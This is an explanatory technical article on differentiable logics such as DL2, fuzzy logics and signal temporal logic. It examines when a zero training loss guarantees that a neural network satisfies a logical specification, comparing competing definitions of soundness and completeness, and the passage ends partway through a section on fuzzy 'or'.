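# When does zero loss mean that a logical specification is satisfied?

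## What does it mean for a training loss to be sound for a logical specification?

Differentiable logics are methods for training a neural network to obey a logical formula. Each translates the formula into a loss, a real-valued function of the network's inputs and outputs, which an ordinary training algorithm minimizes along with the usual error on the data. If the loss can reach zero while the formula is false, training can stop at a network that violates the formula. Training also keeps changing a network that already obeys the formula if the loss stays above zero when the formula is true. Researchers agree that some match between the loss and the formula is necessary, but they have defined it in several incompatible ways, often under the name "soundness".

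### Training a network on a formula

A neural network is a function f that turns a list of numbers (such as the pixels of an image) into another list of numbers (such as a score for each possible label). Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. Training needs a dataset of inputs paired with desired outputs, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputing the gradient each time. For classifiers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability.

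A network can fit its data well and still break rules its designers take for granted. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to an average accuracy of 97.6%. They then used an automated verifier to check whether the correct digit keeps the highest score when every pixel may shift by up to 0.2. The verifier confirmed this for none of the sampled images.

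The rule in that test is a form of adversarial robustness, the standard example of a specification in this field: small changes of the input should change the output only slightly. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, state it for a fixed data point x̂ and two constants ε and δ:

for all x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

Signal temporal logic, a formalism for properties of signals over time, gives each formula a "robustness value", which is a different concept. Suppose ‖·‖ measures the largest change in any coordinate and the network has ten outputs. The conclusion is then twenty comparisons joined by "and", since each output difference must be at most δ and at least −δ.

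Other specifications are built the same way. The smallest parts, called atoms, are comparisons between two numbers, such as u ≤ 3. The connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies" join them, and "for all" ranges over inputs. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019), which presents the best-known differentiable logic to come out of machine learning, gives an example for a classifier of everyday images. The network has no class "people", so the specification adds up its probabilities for baby, boy, woman and so on, and requires the sum to be below ε or above 1 − ε. Flinkow and colleagues photograph a die and forbid the network to report two opposite faces as visible at once.

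To train on such a formula φ, one adds its translation L(φ) to the prediction loss. The combined objective is to choose θ so as to minimise the average, over data points x̂ with labels ŷ, of

prediction loss at (x̂, ŷ) + λ × (largest value of L(φ) over inputs x within ε of x̂)

The constant λ balances the two terms, and Flinkow and colleagues set it so that their gradients have a similar size. Taking the largest value expresses "for all", because if the worst input has zero loss, so does every other. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for that worst input by taking repeated gradient steps and projecting each one back into the allowed region. The projection enforces the premise ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, so L(φ) translates only the conclusion. Fischer and colleagues chose this arrangement because, when they translated the premise as well, the adversary's loss became a sum of two terms of very different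 magnitude, and optimisers greedily reduced one of them. The PGD search can miss the worst input even if L(φ) matches φ perfectly.

Only the logical term is relevant to whether the specification is satisfied. The sum can be at its minimum while the logical term is well above zero, because removing the last violations would increase the prediction error more than it would reduce the logical term.

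### Sound, complete and exact

A loss for a formula φ is *sound* if φ holds for every combination of inputs and weights where the loss is zero. It is *complete* if the loss is zero for every combination where φ holds. It is *exact* if it is both sound and complete, so that the loss is zero if and only if φ holds.

The atom u ≤ 3 illustrates the difference between these properties. The function max(u − 3, 0), called a hinge, is zero up to u = 3 and grows linearly beyond, so it is exact for this atom. Moving the kink to 2 gives max(u − 2, 0), which is still sound but not complete, since at u = 2.5 the atom holds and the loss is 0.5. Moving the kink to 4 gives max(u − 4, 0), which is complete but unsound, since it is zero at u = 3.5, where the atom is false. Neither property is worth much without some degree of the other. A loss that equals 1 everywhere is sound for every formula because it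 is never zero, and a loss that equals 0 everywhere is complete for every formula.

An unsound loss can be zero even when the specification is violated, so a violation can be mistaken for success. An incomplete loss can stay positive after the specification is satisfied, which wastes training effort and perhaps reduces accuracy. An engineer may still choose an incomplete loss on purpose to get a safety margin. For example, max(u − 2, 0) enforces u ≤ 3 with a margin of 1, because it is zero only when u ≤ 2.

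Fuzzy logics instead assign truth values between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully true, so "truth value 1" replaces "zero loss" in the definitions above.

### The indicator loss

The formula (u ≤ 3) or (v ≤ 3), where u and v are two outputs of a network, is false only when both outputs exceed 3. An exact loss must therefore be positive at (u, v) = (5, 5), where each comparison fails by 2, and zero at (3, 5), where the first comparison holds. The formula is small enough to evaluate by hand in any logic, and its value depends on "or", which different logics compute with quite different arithmetic.

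Every formula has an exact loss, the indicator loss, which is 1 where the formula is false and 0 where it is true. It equals 1 at (5, 5), at (4.9, 5), and even at (3.1, 3.1), which nearly satisfies the formula. Its gradient is (0, 0) at all three points, so gradient descent starting from (5, 5) never moves. At the edge of the quadrant, the loss jumps and has no gradient.

Fischer and colleagues begin from this loss. They seek the weights that maximise the probability, over the data, that φ holds for all allowed inputs z. They restate this as minimising the probability that some z is a counterexample, and then as minimising the expected value of the maximum over z of the indicator of ¬φ. They introduce translated losses only after this. An adversary looks for the z that minimises L(¬φ), and the optimiser changes the weights to lower L(φ) at that z. Their theorem that L is zero exactly when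 the formula holds justifies the adversary's step, because it implies that any z with L(¬φ) = 0 is a counterexample.

They correctly describe the optimiser's half as an approximation. The average of the indicator is the share of inputs that violate φ, whereas the average of a translated loss also depends on the size of the violations. For example, one network might violate φ on 1 input in 100 with a loss of 10 each time, and another on 50 in 100 with a loss of 0.1 each time. The indicator averages are 0.01 and 0.5, so the first network is much better by that measure. The translated losses average 0.1 and 0.05, which reverses the order. Exactness determines where the loss is zero, but not how it ranks networks that violate φ.

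Fischer and colleagues say their translation produces a loss that is zero exactly when the constraint holds and is differentiable almost everywhere. The indicator loss for (u ≤ 3) or (v ≤ 3) has both properties, since it is flat everywhere except on the edge of the violating quadrant, and that edge has no area. But it has no slope at the violating points, and this third requirement matters most in practice.

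Translations less crude than the indicator loss can also lack a useful gradient. Fischer and colleagues give the example of Probabilistic Soft Logic, an older system with values between 0 and 1, which translates the formula "x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 1" as max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0). At x₀ = x₁ = 0.2 the formula is false, but the gradient is (0, 0). (They call the expression a loss, although it has the form of a fuzzy truth value, on which 0 means entirely false. The gradient is zero on either reading.) The DL2 translation is |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, which has gradient (−1, −1) at the same point, so a descent step raises both numbers towards 1. The design problem is therefore to keep the zeros of the indicator loss while giving it a useful slope elsewhere.

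### Rival definitions

Fischer and colleagues set the strictest standard. They prove that their loss is zero at a point if and only if the specification is true there under ordinary true-or-false evaluation. The margin loss max(u − 2, 0) fails this standard because it equals 0.5 at u = 2.5, where the specification holds, although it is never zero where the specification is violated.

That statement makes sense only for a logic in which zero means true. Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, generalised it by splitting the range of possible values in two and designating one part as "true". They define a logic as sound when a formula's value falls in the designated part if and only if the formula is true. The designated part is 0 for DL2, 1 for fuzzy logics, and every number above 0 for signal temporal logic. They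 call this condition soundness and leave completeness for future work, but "if and only if" already includes both, so their condition is exactness.

Whether the condition holds depends heavily on where the boundary of the designated scores is drawn. If the atom u ≤ 3 is scored as 3 − u, then at u = 3 the atom is true but its score is 0, which is not designated. The condition fails there only because of how one boundary value is classified. Fuzzy logics raise a further difficulty, which Slusarz and colleagues acknowledge. They take "true" on the logical side to mean absolute truth in the fuzzy sense, so the condition compares one fuzzy evaluation with another and does not establish whether the formula holds in the ordinary sense.

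A year later, largely the same group judged logics by proof instead of truth. Ślusarz and colleagues had extended the language with "for all" and "there exists" over real numbers, and no procedure can decide the truth of every such formula. They therefore compared each logic with LJ, Gerhard Gentzen's system of proof rules, plus a rule that settles comparisons between concrete numbers. A logic is sound if every formula with the value for full truth has a proof in this system, and complete if every formula with a proof has that value. Soundness now requires only the first of these conditions, so the margin loss counts as sound but incomplete.

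Their counterexample to completeness is ¬(5 ≤ 3), which LJ proves in three steps. In Gödel fuzzy logic, they give 5 ≤ 3 the truth value 0.75, because 5 exceeds 3 by a quarter of their sum. Negation subtracts this value from 1, so ¬(5 ≤ 3) has the value 0.25 even though it is true. Because soundness is also judged by provability in LJ, a logic counts as unsound if it gives full truth to a true formula that LJ cannot derive, even though the network does what the specification requires.

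*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) observes that the field had "no consensus" on how to state soundness, or on whether to state it at all. The paper returns to true-or-false evaluation and requires that a formula with the value for "true" be true and a formula with the value for "false" be false. This rules out giving a true formula the value for "false", a case that neither direction of the LJ definition mentions. The requirement doesn't apply to values in between, so it allows a truth value of 0.75 for the false comparison 5 ≤ 3 and 0.25 for its negation.

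They wrote their proofs in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and this exposed errors in their earlier pen-and-paper work. For example, they had wrongly assumed, by analogy with other fuzzy logics, that the Yager logic was sound.

The two-ended definition works less well when the scale has no ends. In signal temporal logic, "true" and "false" would be plus and minus infinity. No comparison or combination of comparisons reaches either value, so the definition holds only because there are no cases to test. Affeldt and colleagues call such a proof vacuous. They tried counting every value of at least 0 as true and every negative value as false, but negation caused a problem. The formula 3 = 3 scores 0, and its negation scores −0, which is also 0, so both count as true. Affeldt and colleagues kept these intervals and removed negation from the language.

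Whether signal temporal logic counts as sound has therefore depended on the definition of soundness. Ślusarz and colleagues reported in 2023 that it was neither sound nor complete with respect to LJ. A year later, a team with some of the same members proved it sound for formulas without negation.

The journal version, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), adds proof rules designed for DL2 and for a restricted signal temporal logic. It proves these rules sound in the usual sense, that every formula they derive is true in the numerical semantics. The 2023 paper called this direction, from proof to numerical value, completeness.

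Flinkow and colleagues accept a whole half-line as true. Their theorem, which they also label soundness, states that a formula is true if and only if its value is at most 0, when "and" and "or" are computed with the maximum and minimum. For such a logic "zero loss" has to be read as "loss of zero or less". They give as their reason for using the whole real line, negative numbers included, that it matches the range of cross-entropy, the prediction loss to which they add the logical one. They also see an advantage in the slope. An exact loss that never goes below zero is flat wherever the formula holds, so a search for the input with the largest L(φ) gets no direction from a point that currently complies. (DL2's own adversary minimises L(¬φ) instead, which for a simple comparison does slope there, so the complaint applies to the combined objective above more than to the original procedure.)

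Their theorem covers negation because they define "not φ" as true when the value of φ is at least 0. Both φ and "not φ" are then true when that value is exactly 0. Their definition of truth allows this overlap, but Affeldt and colleagues treat it as a failure of soundness and had to give up negation.

The same line of work introduced the term "adequacy", in two senses. Flinkow and colleagues use "logical adequacy" for the algebraic laws that connectives obey. Their connectives obey most of the laws of linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources that one cannot freely copy or discard. Breaking one of these laws, for example with an "and" whose value depends on how one brackets it, would not directly show whether a trained network satisfies φ. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) call a logic adequate if a low loss guarantees satisfaction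 and a satisfying network has a low loss. They argue that the DL2 theorem is of little use because in practice the loss is never exactly 0.

If satisfaction is a yes-or-no matter, a low loss need not mean that a formula is satisfied, even when zero loss does. The hinge for u ≤ 3 equals 0.001 at u = 3.001, where the atom is false. More generally, suppose a formula is true at some points and false at others, and its loss is continuous and exact. For any positive threshold, some point just across the boundary violates the formula but has a loss below the threshold. Capucci and colleagues conclude that satisfaction itself should come in degrees, and they define the degree as e raised to the power of minus the loss. Lowering the loss then increases satisfaction by definition, which leaves them to prove that this degree agrees with a graded notion of provability.

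## Why is the DL2 loss zero exactly when the formula holds?

DL2 computes the loss of a formula from the losses of its parts. A true atom gets 0 and a false atom gets a positive number. "And" adds the losses of its parts, and "or" multiplies them. A sum of non-negative numbers is zero exactly when all of them are zero, and a product is zero exactly when at least one factor is, so the loss of the whole formula is zero exactly when the formula is true. Negation and strict inequality need special handling.

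### The translation

An atom compares two terms, t and t′. Fischer and colleagues let a term be any real-valued function of the inputs and weights that is differentiable almost everywhere, such as a constant, one output of the network or the distance between two outputs. Their rules use one constant, ξ, which can be any positive number.

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| t ≠ t′ | ξ if t = t′, otherwise 0 |
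| t = t′ | the loss of "t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t" |
| t < t′ | the loss of "t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′" |
| φ and ψ | L(φ) + L(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | L(φ) × L(ψ) |

The loss for t = t′ is |t − t′|. The loss for t < t′ is the hinge, plus ξ when the two terms are equal. Fischer and colleagues set ξ to 1 in all their experiments and found that its value made little difference.

Negation has no row in this table. DL2 removes every "not" before it computes anything, by replacing the negated formula with an equivalent one.

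| Negated formula | Replacement |
|---|---|
| not (t ≤ t′) | t′ < t |
| not (t < t′) | t′ ≤ t |
| not (t = t′) | t ≠ t′ |
| not (t ≠ t′) | t = t′ |
| not (φ and ψ) | (not φ) or (not ψ) |
| not (φ or ψ) | (not φ) and (not ψ) |
| not (not φ) | φ |

There is no separate rule for "φ implies ψ" either. One writes it as "(not φ) or ψ", so it becomes a product.

For the formula (u ≤ 3) or (v ≤ 3), each hinge equals 2 at (u, v) = (5, 5), so the loss is 2 × 2 = 4. At (3, 5) the first comparison holds, so the loss is 0 × 2 = 0. Unlike the indicator loss, this loss decreases as the point gets closer to satisfying the formula, from 4 at (5, 5) to 3.8 at (4.9, 5) and 0.01 at (3.1, 3.1).

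Where both comparisons fail, the gradient is (v − 3, u − 3), so the slope for each output is the amount by which the other exceeds 3. At (5, 5) the gradient is (2, 2), and descent lowers both outputs equally. At (5, 3.1) it is (0.1, 2), and descent mostly lowers v, which is much closer to its limit. This suits an "or", since only one comparison needs to be true.

### The proof by induction

Theorem 1 of the DL2 paper states that L(φ) = 0 if and only if φ is true, for every formula and all values of the inputs and weights. Fischer and colleagues say that the theorem holds by construction and justify each connective in a sentence. The full argument is an induction on the formula's structure.

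Every loss is non-negative because the hinge is never below 0, the loss for ≠ is either 0 or ξ, and sums and products of non-negative numbers are non-negative.

The next step removes negation. Each replacement in the second table preserves the formula's truth value and either deletes a "not" or moves it onto a shorter formula, so the process ends with a formula that contains no "not". Rewriting the atoms = and < in terms of ≤ and ≠ then leaves only four cases.

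- For t ≤ t′, the hinge max(t − t′, 0) is zero exactly when t − t′ is at most 0, which is what the atom states.
- For t ≠ t′, the loss is zero exactly when the terms differ, because ξ is positive.
- For "φ and ψ", assume the theorem for φ and for ψ. If both are true, both losses are zero and so is their sum. If the sum is zero, then L(φ) = −L(ψ). The left side is at least 0 and the right side is at most 0, so both losses are zero and both formulas are true.
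- For "φ or ψ", a product of two real numbers is zero exactly when one of them is zero. By assumption, this happens exactly when φ or ψ is true.

The "and" case depends on the losses being non-negative. If the atoms u ≤ 3 and v ≤ 3 were scored by the signed differences u − 3 and v − 3 instead of the hinge, the formula (u ≤ 3) and (v ≤ 3) would score 2 + (−2) = 0 at (u, v) = (5, 1), although u ≤ 3 is false. The "or" case needs no condition on signs, since a product is zero exactly when at least one of its factors is zero. But the product must still be non-negative, because it may be one part of a larger "and".

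Ślusarz and colleagues reverse the DL2 scale so that values run from minus infinity up to 0 and larger means truer, as in other logics. For an "or" with two parts, the product of two negative values is positive, which is off this scale, so they put a minus sign in front of it. For an "or" with n parts, Affeldt and colleagues multiply the product by (−1) to the power n + 1.

### What the theorem leaves open

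The proof would also work if the loss for "and" were the larger of the two parts' losses and the loss for "or" were the smaller. The running example would then have a loss of 2 at (5, 5) instead of 4, with the same zeros. The reason for preferring products must therefore come from optimization, and Fischer and colleagues cite Evans and Grefenstette (2018), who compared the options and found multiplication best suited to gradient descent.

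Equivalent formulas always have the same zeros, but their losses can be very different elsewhere. The atom u ≤ 3 is equivalent to "(u < 3) or (u = 3)". Above 3, the first has loss u − 3 and the second has loss (u − 3)². At u = 3.1, the losses are 0.1 and 0.01, and the slope of the second approaches zero as u approaches 3.

Fischer and colleagues use this freedom in formulas that require the largest entry of a list of numbers to stay below a bound b. Written as a single atom, this requirement gives a gradient only for the largest entry. They replace it with one comparison per entry, which gives a gradient for every entry that breaks the bound, and report that the search becomes much faster.

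A loss that is zero exactly when the formula holds need not measure distance to the nearest solution. In *Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization*, Zhang, Fu and Ravindran (2026) give the example "x = 1 and y = x", whose only solution is (1, 1). They score it as (x − 1)² + (y − x)². Moving from (2, 2) to (2, 1) brings the point closer to the solution, but the score rises from 1 to 2. The DL2 loss, |x − 1| + |y − x|, has the same values at these two points, so it rises too.

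### Exact arithmetic and finite values

The "or" case uses the fact that two positive real numbers have a positive product. On a computer, the product of two very small positive numbers can round to 0, and the theorem then fails for the computed loss even though it holds for the mathematical one.

The theorem also assumes that every term has a finite value. One of the DL2 training constraints requires the logarithm of the correct label's probability to exceed a threshold δ. If that probability is 0, or rounds to 0, the logarithm is minus infinity and the atom's loss is infinite. If "or" joins this atom to a comparison that holds, the formula is true, but its loss is infinity times 0, which is undefined in real arithmetic. Standard computer arithmetic returns NaN ("not a number"), so the optimizer receives neither a zero nor a usable gradient.

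NaN also breaks the rewriting of negation. For real numbers, "not (a < b)" and "b ≤ a" agree because any two real numbers are comparable. Krahl, Güdemann and Wallentowitz (2025), in *parSAT*, point out that this fails when b is NaN. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a < b and b ≤ a are both false, while "not (a < b)" is true. Their program records which comparisons came from a negation and gives those a loss of 0 when either side is NaN. The published DL2 rules don't include this check, and don't need it as long as all terms are real numbers.

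### Why negation cannot be an operation on the loss

In most logics, the value of "not φ" depends only on the value of φ, but DL2's loss for "not φ" cannot be computed from its loss for φ alone. For example, the atom u ≤ 3 holds at both u = 1 and u = 2.9, so its loss is 0 at both points. Its negation, 3 < u, has loss 2 at the first point and 0.1 at the second. A function that receives only the number 0 cannot return both values. The hinge discards the margin by which the atom holds, so DL2 computes the negation's loss from the terms inside the comparison.

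An exact negation operation would have to map 0 to a positive number, because the negation of a true formula is false, and map every positive number to 0. Applying it twice would then give a positive constant wherever φ is false and 0 wherever φ is true. This is again the indicator loss, up to a constant factor, which has no slope for an optimizer to follow.

DL2 has this difficulty because its scale starts at 0, which means true, and has no upper end that could mean entirely false. Reversing the scale would require sending 0 to a largest number, and there is none. Ślusarz and colleagues note that the original DL2 has a value for "true" but none for "false". Fuzzy logics, by contrast, run from 0 to 1, so subtracting from 1 reverses the scale. Signal temporal logic uses all real numbers, and changing the sign reverses their order.

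Adding infinity as a value for "false" does not solve the problem. Negation could then map a loss a to 1/a, which swaps 0 and infinity and reverses the order, but this is not exact. If φ has loss 2, then φ is false and "not φ" is true, yet "not φ" would get loss 1/2. It would get loss zero only if φ had infinite loss.

Rewriting avoids all this, with the modest drawback that the program needs the formula itself, because it cannot negate a loss supplied as a finished function. Affeldt and colleagues therefore mark negation in DL2 as undefined, and their computer-checked soundness proof covers the fragment without it. Their language has only the comparisons ≤ and =, so the proof does not cover ≠ or <, where the DL2 loss is least well behaved.

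Ślusarz and colleagues also leave out negation and implication, and they title their result "DL2 is sound and incomplete". This appears to contradict Theorem 1, but they give no formula that is true and has a positive loss. They say they omit completeness because their version of DL2 lacks some connectives. The induction above proves both directions under ordinary true-or-false evaluation when negation is treated as rewriting.

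### The jump at a strict inequality

For the atom x < 3, the DL2 loss is max(x − 3, 0), plus ξ if x is exactly 3. With ξ = 1 it takes these values:

| x | Is x < 3 true? | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | no | 0.1 |
| 3.001 | no | 0.001 |
| 3 | no | 1 |
| 2.999 | yes | 0 |

As x approaches 3 from above, the loss tends to 0, although all of these points violate the formula. The loss is 1 at x = 3 and 0 just below it. The theorem still holds because the loss is positive at every violating point. Without the extra ξ, the theorem would fail at x = 3, where the hinge alone is 0 but the formula is false.

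An exact loss for a strict inequality such as x < 3 must be discontinuous. A continuous loss that is zero for every x below 3 must also be zero at 3, because its value there is the limit of its values from the left. But the inequality is false at 3, so an exact loss must be positive there. This problem doesn't arise for x ≤ 3, which also holds at 3.

Gradient descent cannot use the jump because the extra term is constant on each side of 3. Its slope is zero wherever it is defined, so training on x < 3 follows the same gradients as training on x ≤ 3. This probably explains why ξ mattered so little in the experiments. A network can also settle just on the wrong side of the boundary, with a loss near zero. Training with a small safety margin prevents this.

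Strict inequalities are common. All the supervised training constraints in the DL2 paper end in one. DL2 also expands the requirement that a classifier choose class y into strict inequalities, which say that every other class has a smaller probability than y. If one other class ties with y, the loss is 1. If that class is more probable than y by 0.001, the loss is only 0.001, although the network is further from the right answer.

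The jump also appears in the standard robustness specification if the premise ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε stays in the loss. The negated premise is the strict inequality ε < ‖x − x̂‖, and its loss multiplies the loss of the conclusion. With ε = 0.2, this multiplier is 0.01 for a violation at distance 0.19 from x̂ and 1 for the same violation at distance exactly 0.2. DL2 avoids this distortion in training by replacing the premise with a projection step.

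The DL2 loss can get arbitrarily close to zero even when the specification is contradictory. No number satisfies "x < 3 and 3 ≤ x", and the loss for this specification is |x − 3|, plus 1 at x = 3. The loss is correctly never zero, but it approaches zero as x approaches 3. A steadily falling loss is therefore no evidence that a specification can be satisfied.

### Is the rival loss unsound or only flat?

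The Probabilistic Soft Logic expression for "x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 1", max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0), has value 0 as well as zero gradient at (0.2, 0.2). Fischer and colleagues call this expression a loss. If it were one, it would be unsound, because it is zero at a point that violates the formula. It would also be incomplete, because it equals 1 at (1, 1), where the formula holds.

The expression behaves correctly when read as a truth value, where 1 means true. It is 0 at (0.2, 0.2), and for inputs between 0 and 1 it reaches 1 only at (1, 1). Subtracting it from 1 gives the matching loss, which simplifies to the smaller of 2 − x₀ − x₁ and 1. For inputs in this range, the DL2 loss is 2 − x₀ − x₁, so the matching loss is the DL2 loss capped at 1 and has the same zeros. At the starting point, the DL2 loss is 1.6 and the capped loss is 1. The cap makes the loss flat wherever x₀ + x₁ is below 1, which is half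 of the square of possible inputs. The example therefore shows a problem with the loss's slope, not its soundness.

DL2 can also fail this way. The "people" constraint forbids a probability p between ε and 1 − ε, and the loss in that range is (p − ε) × (1 − ε − p). For ε = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the loss is 0.2025 but its slope with respect to p is zero, so the gradient gives no direction for reducing the violation.

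This problem is much milder, because the loss is flat only at the midpoint, and any shift from there sends p towards the nearer limit. Fischer and colleagues tested a similar conflict by searching for a number below −c or above c. Between those bounds, the loss for a candidate i is c² − i², which is flat only at i = 0. They found a solution in every run, for a wide range of values of c.

### Earlier losses with the same zeros

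Researchers in software testing and automated reasoning built such functions long before anyone trained networks on them. Fu and Su (2016), in *Mathematical Execution*, call them representing functions and trace the idea to a 1931 definition by Kurt Gödel, which amounts to the indicator loss. Later constructions replaced the value of 1 for a false formula with a number that shrinks as the formula gets closer to holding.

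Search-based software testing is one source of these constructions. Testing a particular branch of a program requires an input that makes the branch's condition true. A search algorithm tries to find one by lowering the "branch distance", which measures how far the current input is from satisfying the condition. Slides from the EvoSuite test-generation project date the field to a 1976 paper by Webb Miller and David Spooner on floating-point test data. *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (McMinn, 2004) surveys later work and notes that generating test data is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can always succeed.

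Bogdan Korel's 1990 version scored one comparison at a time with a signed number. It had no formula for "and". To follow a path through several conditions, the search satisfied them one at a time and rejected any change that broke a condition it had already satisfied. Nigel Tracey and colleagues (1998) scored compound conditions directly. They added the penalties for "and", took the smaller penalty for "or" and moved negation inwards to the comparisons. They also added a fixed constant K to the penalty for every false comparison.

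With that constant, a false "and" has a Tracey cost of at least K because one of its parts does, and a false "or" does because both of its parts do. Any cost below K therefore means that the condition is true, whereas DL2 has no such threshold. The drawback is that Tracey's cost jumps at the boundary of every atom, including u ≤ 3.

Fu and Su use squared differences as distances, and add a small constant η only when a strict comparison or ≠ fails. They sum the distances of all the conditions along a path to find an input that follows it, and multiply distances to find an input that lies exactly on the boundary of at least one condition.

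In the same year, the two researchers released XSat, which decides whether any floating-point numbers satisfy a given formula. Ben Khadra, Stoffel and Kunz built a faster solver on the same method in *goSAT* and wrote the method out in formulas. They first remove negation and rearrange the formula into a list of clauses, all of which must hold, where each clause is an "or" of comparisons. To compute the loss, they multiply the distances for the comparisons in each clause, then add up the products. DL2 also uses a sum for "and" and a product for "or". The distance between two numbers is the difference between their bit patterns, which for positive numbers is the number of steps from one to the other through the numbers the computer can represent.

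In the table, the last column gives the loss of (u ≤ 3) or (v ≤ 3) at (5, 5).

| Construction | u ≤ 3 when false | u < 3 when false | "and" | "or" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracey and colleagues | u − 3 + K | u − 3 + K | sum | smaller value | 2 + K |
| Fu and Su | (u − 3)² | (u − 3)² + η | sum | product | 16 |
| Ben Khadra and colleagues | steps from 3 to u | steps from 3 to u, plus 1 | sum | product | about 10³¹ |
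| Fischer and colleagues | u − 3 | u − 3, or ξ at u = 3 | sum | product | 4 |

The value in the third row is enormous because there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ double-precision numbers between 3 and 5. Krahl and colleagues report that XSat required its loss to be non-negative and exact, properties that DL2's loss also has. For the atoms, DL2 replaced XSat's bit-level distance with a hinge. Fischer and colleagues observe that the bit-level distance is differentiable nowhere, which rules out gradient descent, whereas the hinge has a slope almost everywhere.

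The solvers' results also show that the guarantee is one-sided in practice, because a search that ends above zero doesn't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. Ben Khadra and colleagues ran goSAT with several optimizers on 214 benchmark formulas. With the best optimizer, it reached zero on 91 and labelled the other 123 unsatisfiable because the search had ended above zero. Z3, a conventional solver, confirmed every solution that goSAT returned. But MathSat, another conventional solver, found solutions for 100 formulas, so at least nine of the unsatisfiable labels were wrong. Zhang and colleagues reduced such errors with a three-stage search whose last stage accepts only an exact zero. Their solver missed 2 of 347 satisfiable formulas and never reported a false solution.

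## When does full truth in a fuzzy logic mean that the formula is satisfied?

A fuzzy logic gives each formula a truth value between 0 and 1, which it computes from the truth values of the formula's parts. Whether a value of 1 means that the formula is satisfied depends mainly on the operation for "or". In Gödel and product logic, "or" returns 1 only when at least one of its parts has the value 1. In Łukasiewicz and Yager logic, several partly true parts can add up to 1, so a formula can have the value 1 even when every part counts as false. Negation and implication cause further problems, even in Gödel and product logic.

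### The connectives and the loss

Let x and y be the truth values of two formulas. In the versions that Ślusarz and colleagues compare, all four logics compute "not" as 1 − x, but they differ in the other connectives.

| Logic | x and y | x or y | x implies y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | max(1 − x, y) |
| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 1 − x + xy |
| Łukasiewicz | max(x + y − 1, 0) | min(x + y, 1) | min(1 − x + y, 1) |
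| Yager | max(1 − ((1 − x)ᵖ + (1 − y)ᵖ)^(1/p), 0) | min((xᵖ + yᵖ)^(1/p), 1) | min(((1 − x)ᵖ + yᵖ)^(1/p), 1) |

Yager logic has a parameter p, which is at least 1. At p = 1 it is Łukasiewicz logic, and as p grows it approaches Gödel logic. Every entry in the last column equals "(not x) or y". When x and y are each 0 or 1, all four logics agree with ordinary logic.

Most of these operations are much older than deep learning. Affeldt and colleagues credit Emile van Krieken, Erman Acar and Frank van Harmelen with first proposing them as differentiable logics. The three studied the operations in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2022).

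Two common ways to turn a truth value t into a loss are 1 − t and −log t. Both are zero exactly when t is 1, so the choice between them doesn't affect soundness or completeness, but it does affect the slope. For example, the robustness specification for a network with ten outputs has a conclusion that joins twenty comparisons by "and". If each comparison has the value 0.5 in product logic, the slope of 1 − t with respect to any one of them has size 0.5¹⁹, or about 0.000002, which is too small to train on. The slope of −log t has size 2, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum. However, −log t is infinite when t is 0.

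Product logic combines losses much as DL2 does. If a formula with truth value t has loss −log t, the loss of "and" is the sum of the parts' losses. If the loss is 1 − t instead, the loss of "or" is the product of the parts' losses, (1 − x)(1 − y), where x and y are the parts' truth values. DL2 uses both rules in the same loss.

### Turning comparisons into truth values

The atoms of a fuzzy formula can be numerical comparisons or statements about labels. A comparison such as u ≤ 3 needs a rule that scales it into the range from 0 to 1. A statement about a label can use the network's output directly, so that an output of 0.7 for "cat" is the degree to which "this is a cat" is true. The guarantees differ because u ≤ 3 either holds or doesn't, whatever its score, while an output of 0.7 is neither true nor false until somebody chooses a threshold.

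For comparisons, Affeldt and colleagues measure the amount by which a exceeds b as a share of their sum, and subtract this share from 1:

truth value of a ≤ b = max(1 − max((a − b) / |a + b|, 0), 0)

For 5 ≤ 3, the share is 2/8, so the truth value is 0.75. The atom is exact because the inner maximum is 0 and the value is 1 when a ≤ b holds, while the share is positive and the value is below 1 when it fails.

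The denominator needs the absolute value to handle negative numbers. With the plain sum a + b, the false comparison −3 ≤ −5 would have the negative share 2/(−8). The inner maximum would replace this with 0, so the comparison would get full truth, while the true comparison −5 ≤ −3 would get only 0.75. The computer-checked soundness theorem for Gödel and product logic covers all real numbers and would be false with the plain sum, so the definition used in the proof must contain the absolute value or something equivalent.

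If a = −b, the denominator is 0, so the 2024 paper uses 1 for a true comparison and 0 for a false one. The table in the 2026 journal version by Affeldt and colleagues has 1 for both, which is probably a mistake because it would make 3 ≤ −3 fully true.

The scaling also makes the truth value depend on the size of the numbers. An excess of 2 lowers the value by 0.25 in 5 ≤ 3, but only by 0.001 in 1005 ≤ 1003. If the bound is 0, the share is u/u = 1 for every positive u, so the value is 0. For example, the atom u − 3 ≤ 0 is equivalent to u ≤ 3, but it has the value 0 and no slope at every u above 3, so writing the requirement this way gives the indicator loss.

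### False comparisons that add up to full truth

At (u, v) = (5, 5), the formula (u ≤ 3) or (v ≤ 3) is false, and each comparison has the value 0.75. "Or" gives these results:

| Logic | Truth value | 1 − t | −log t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.288 |
| Product | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.065 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0 | 0 |

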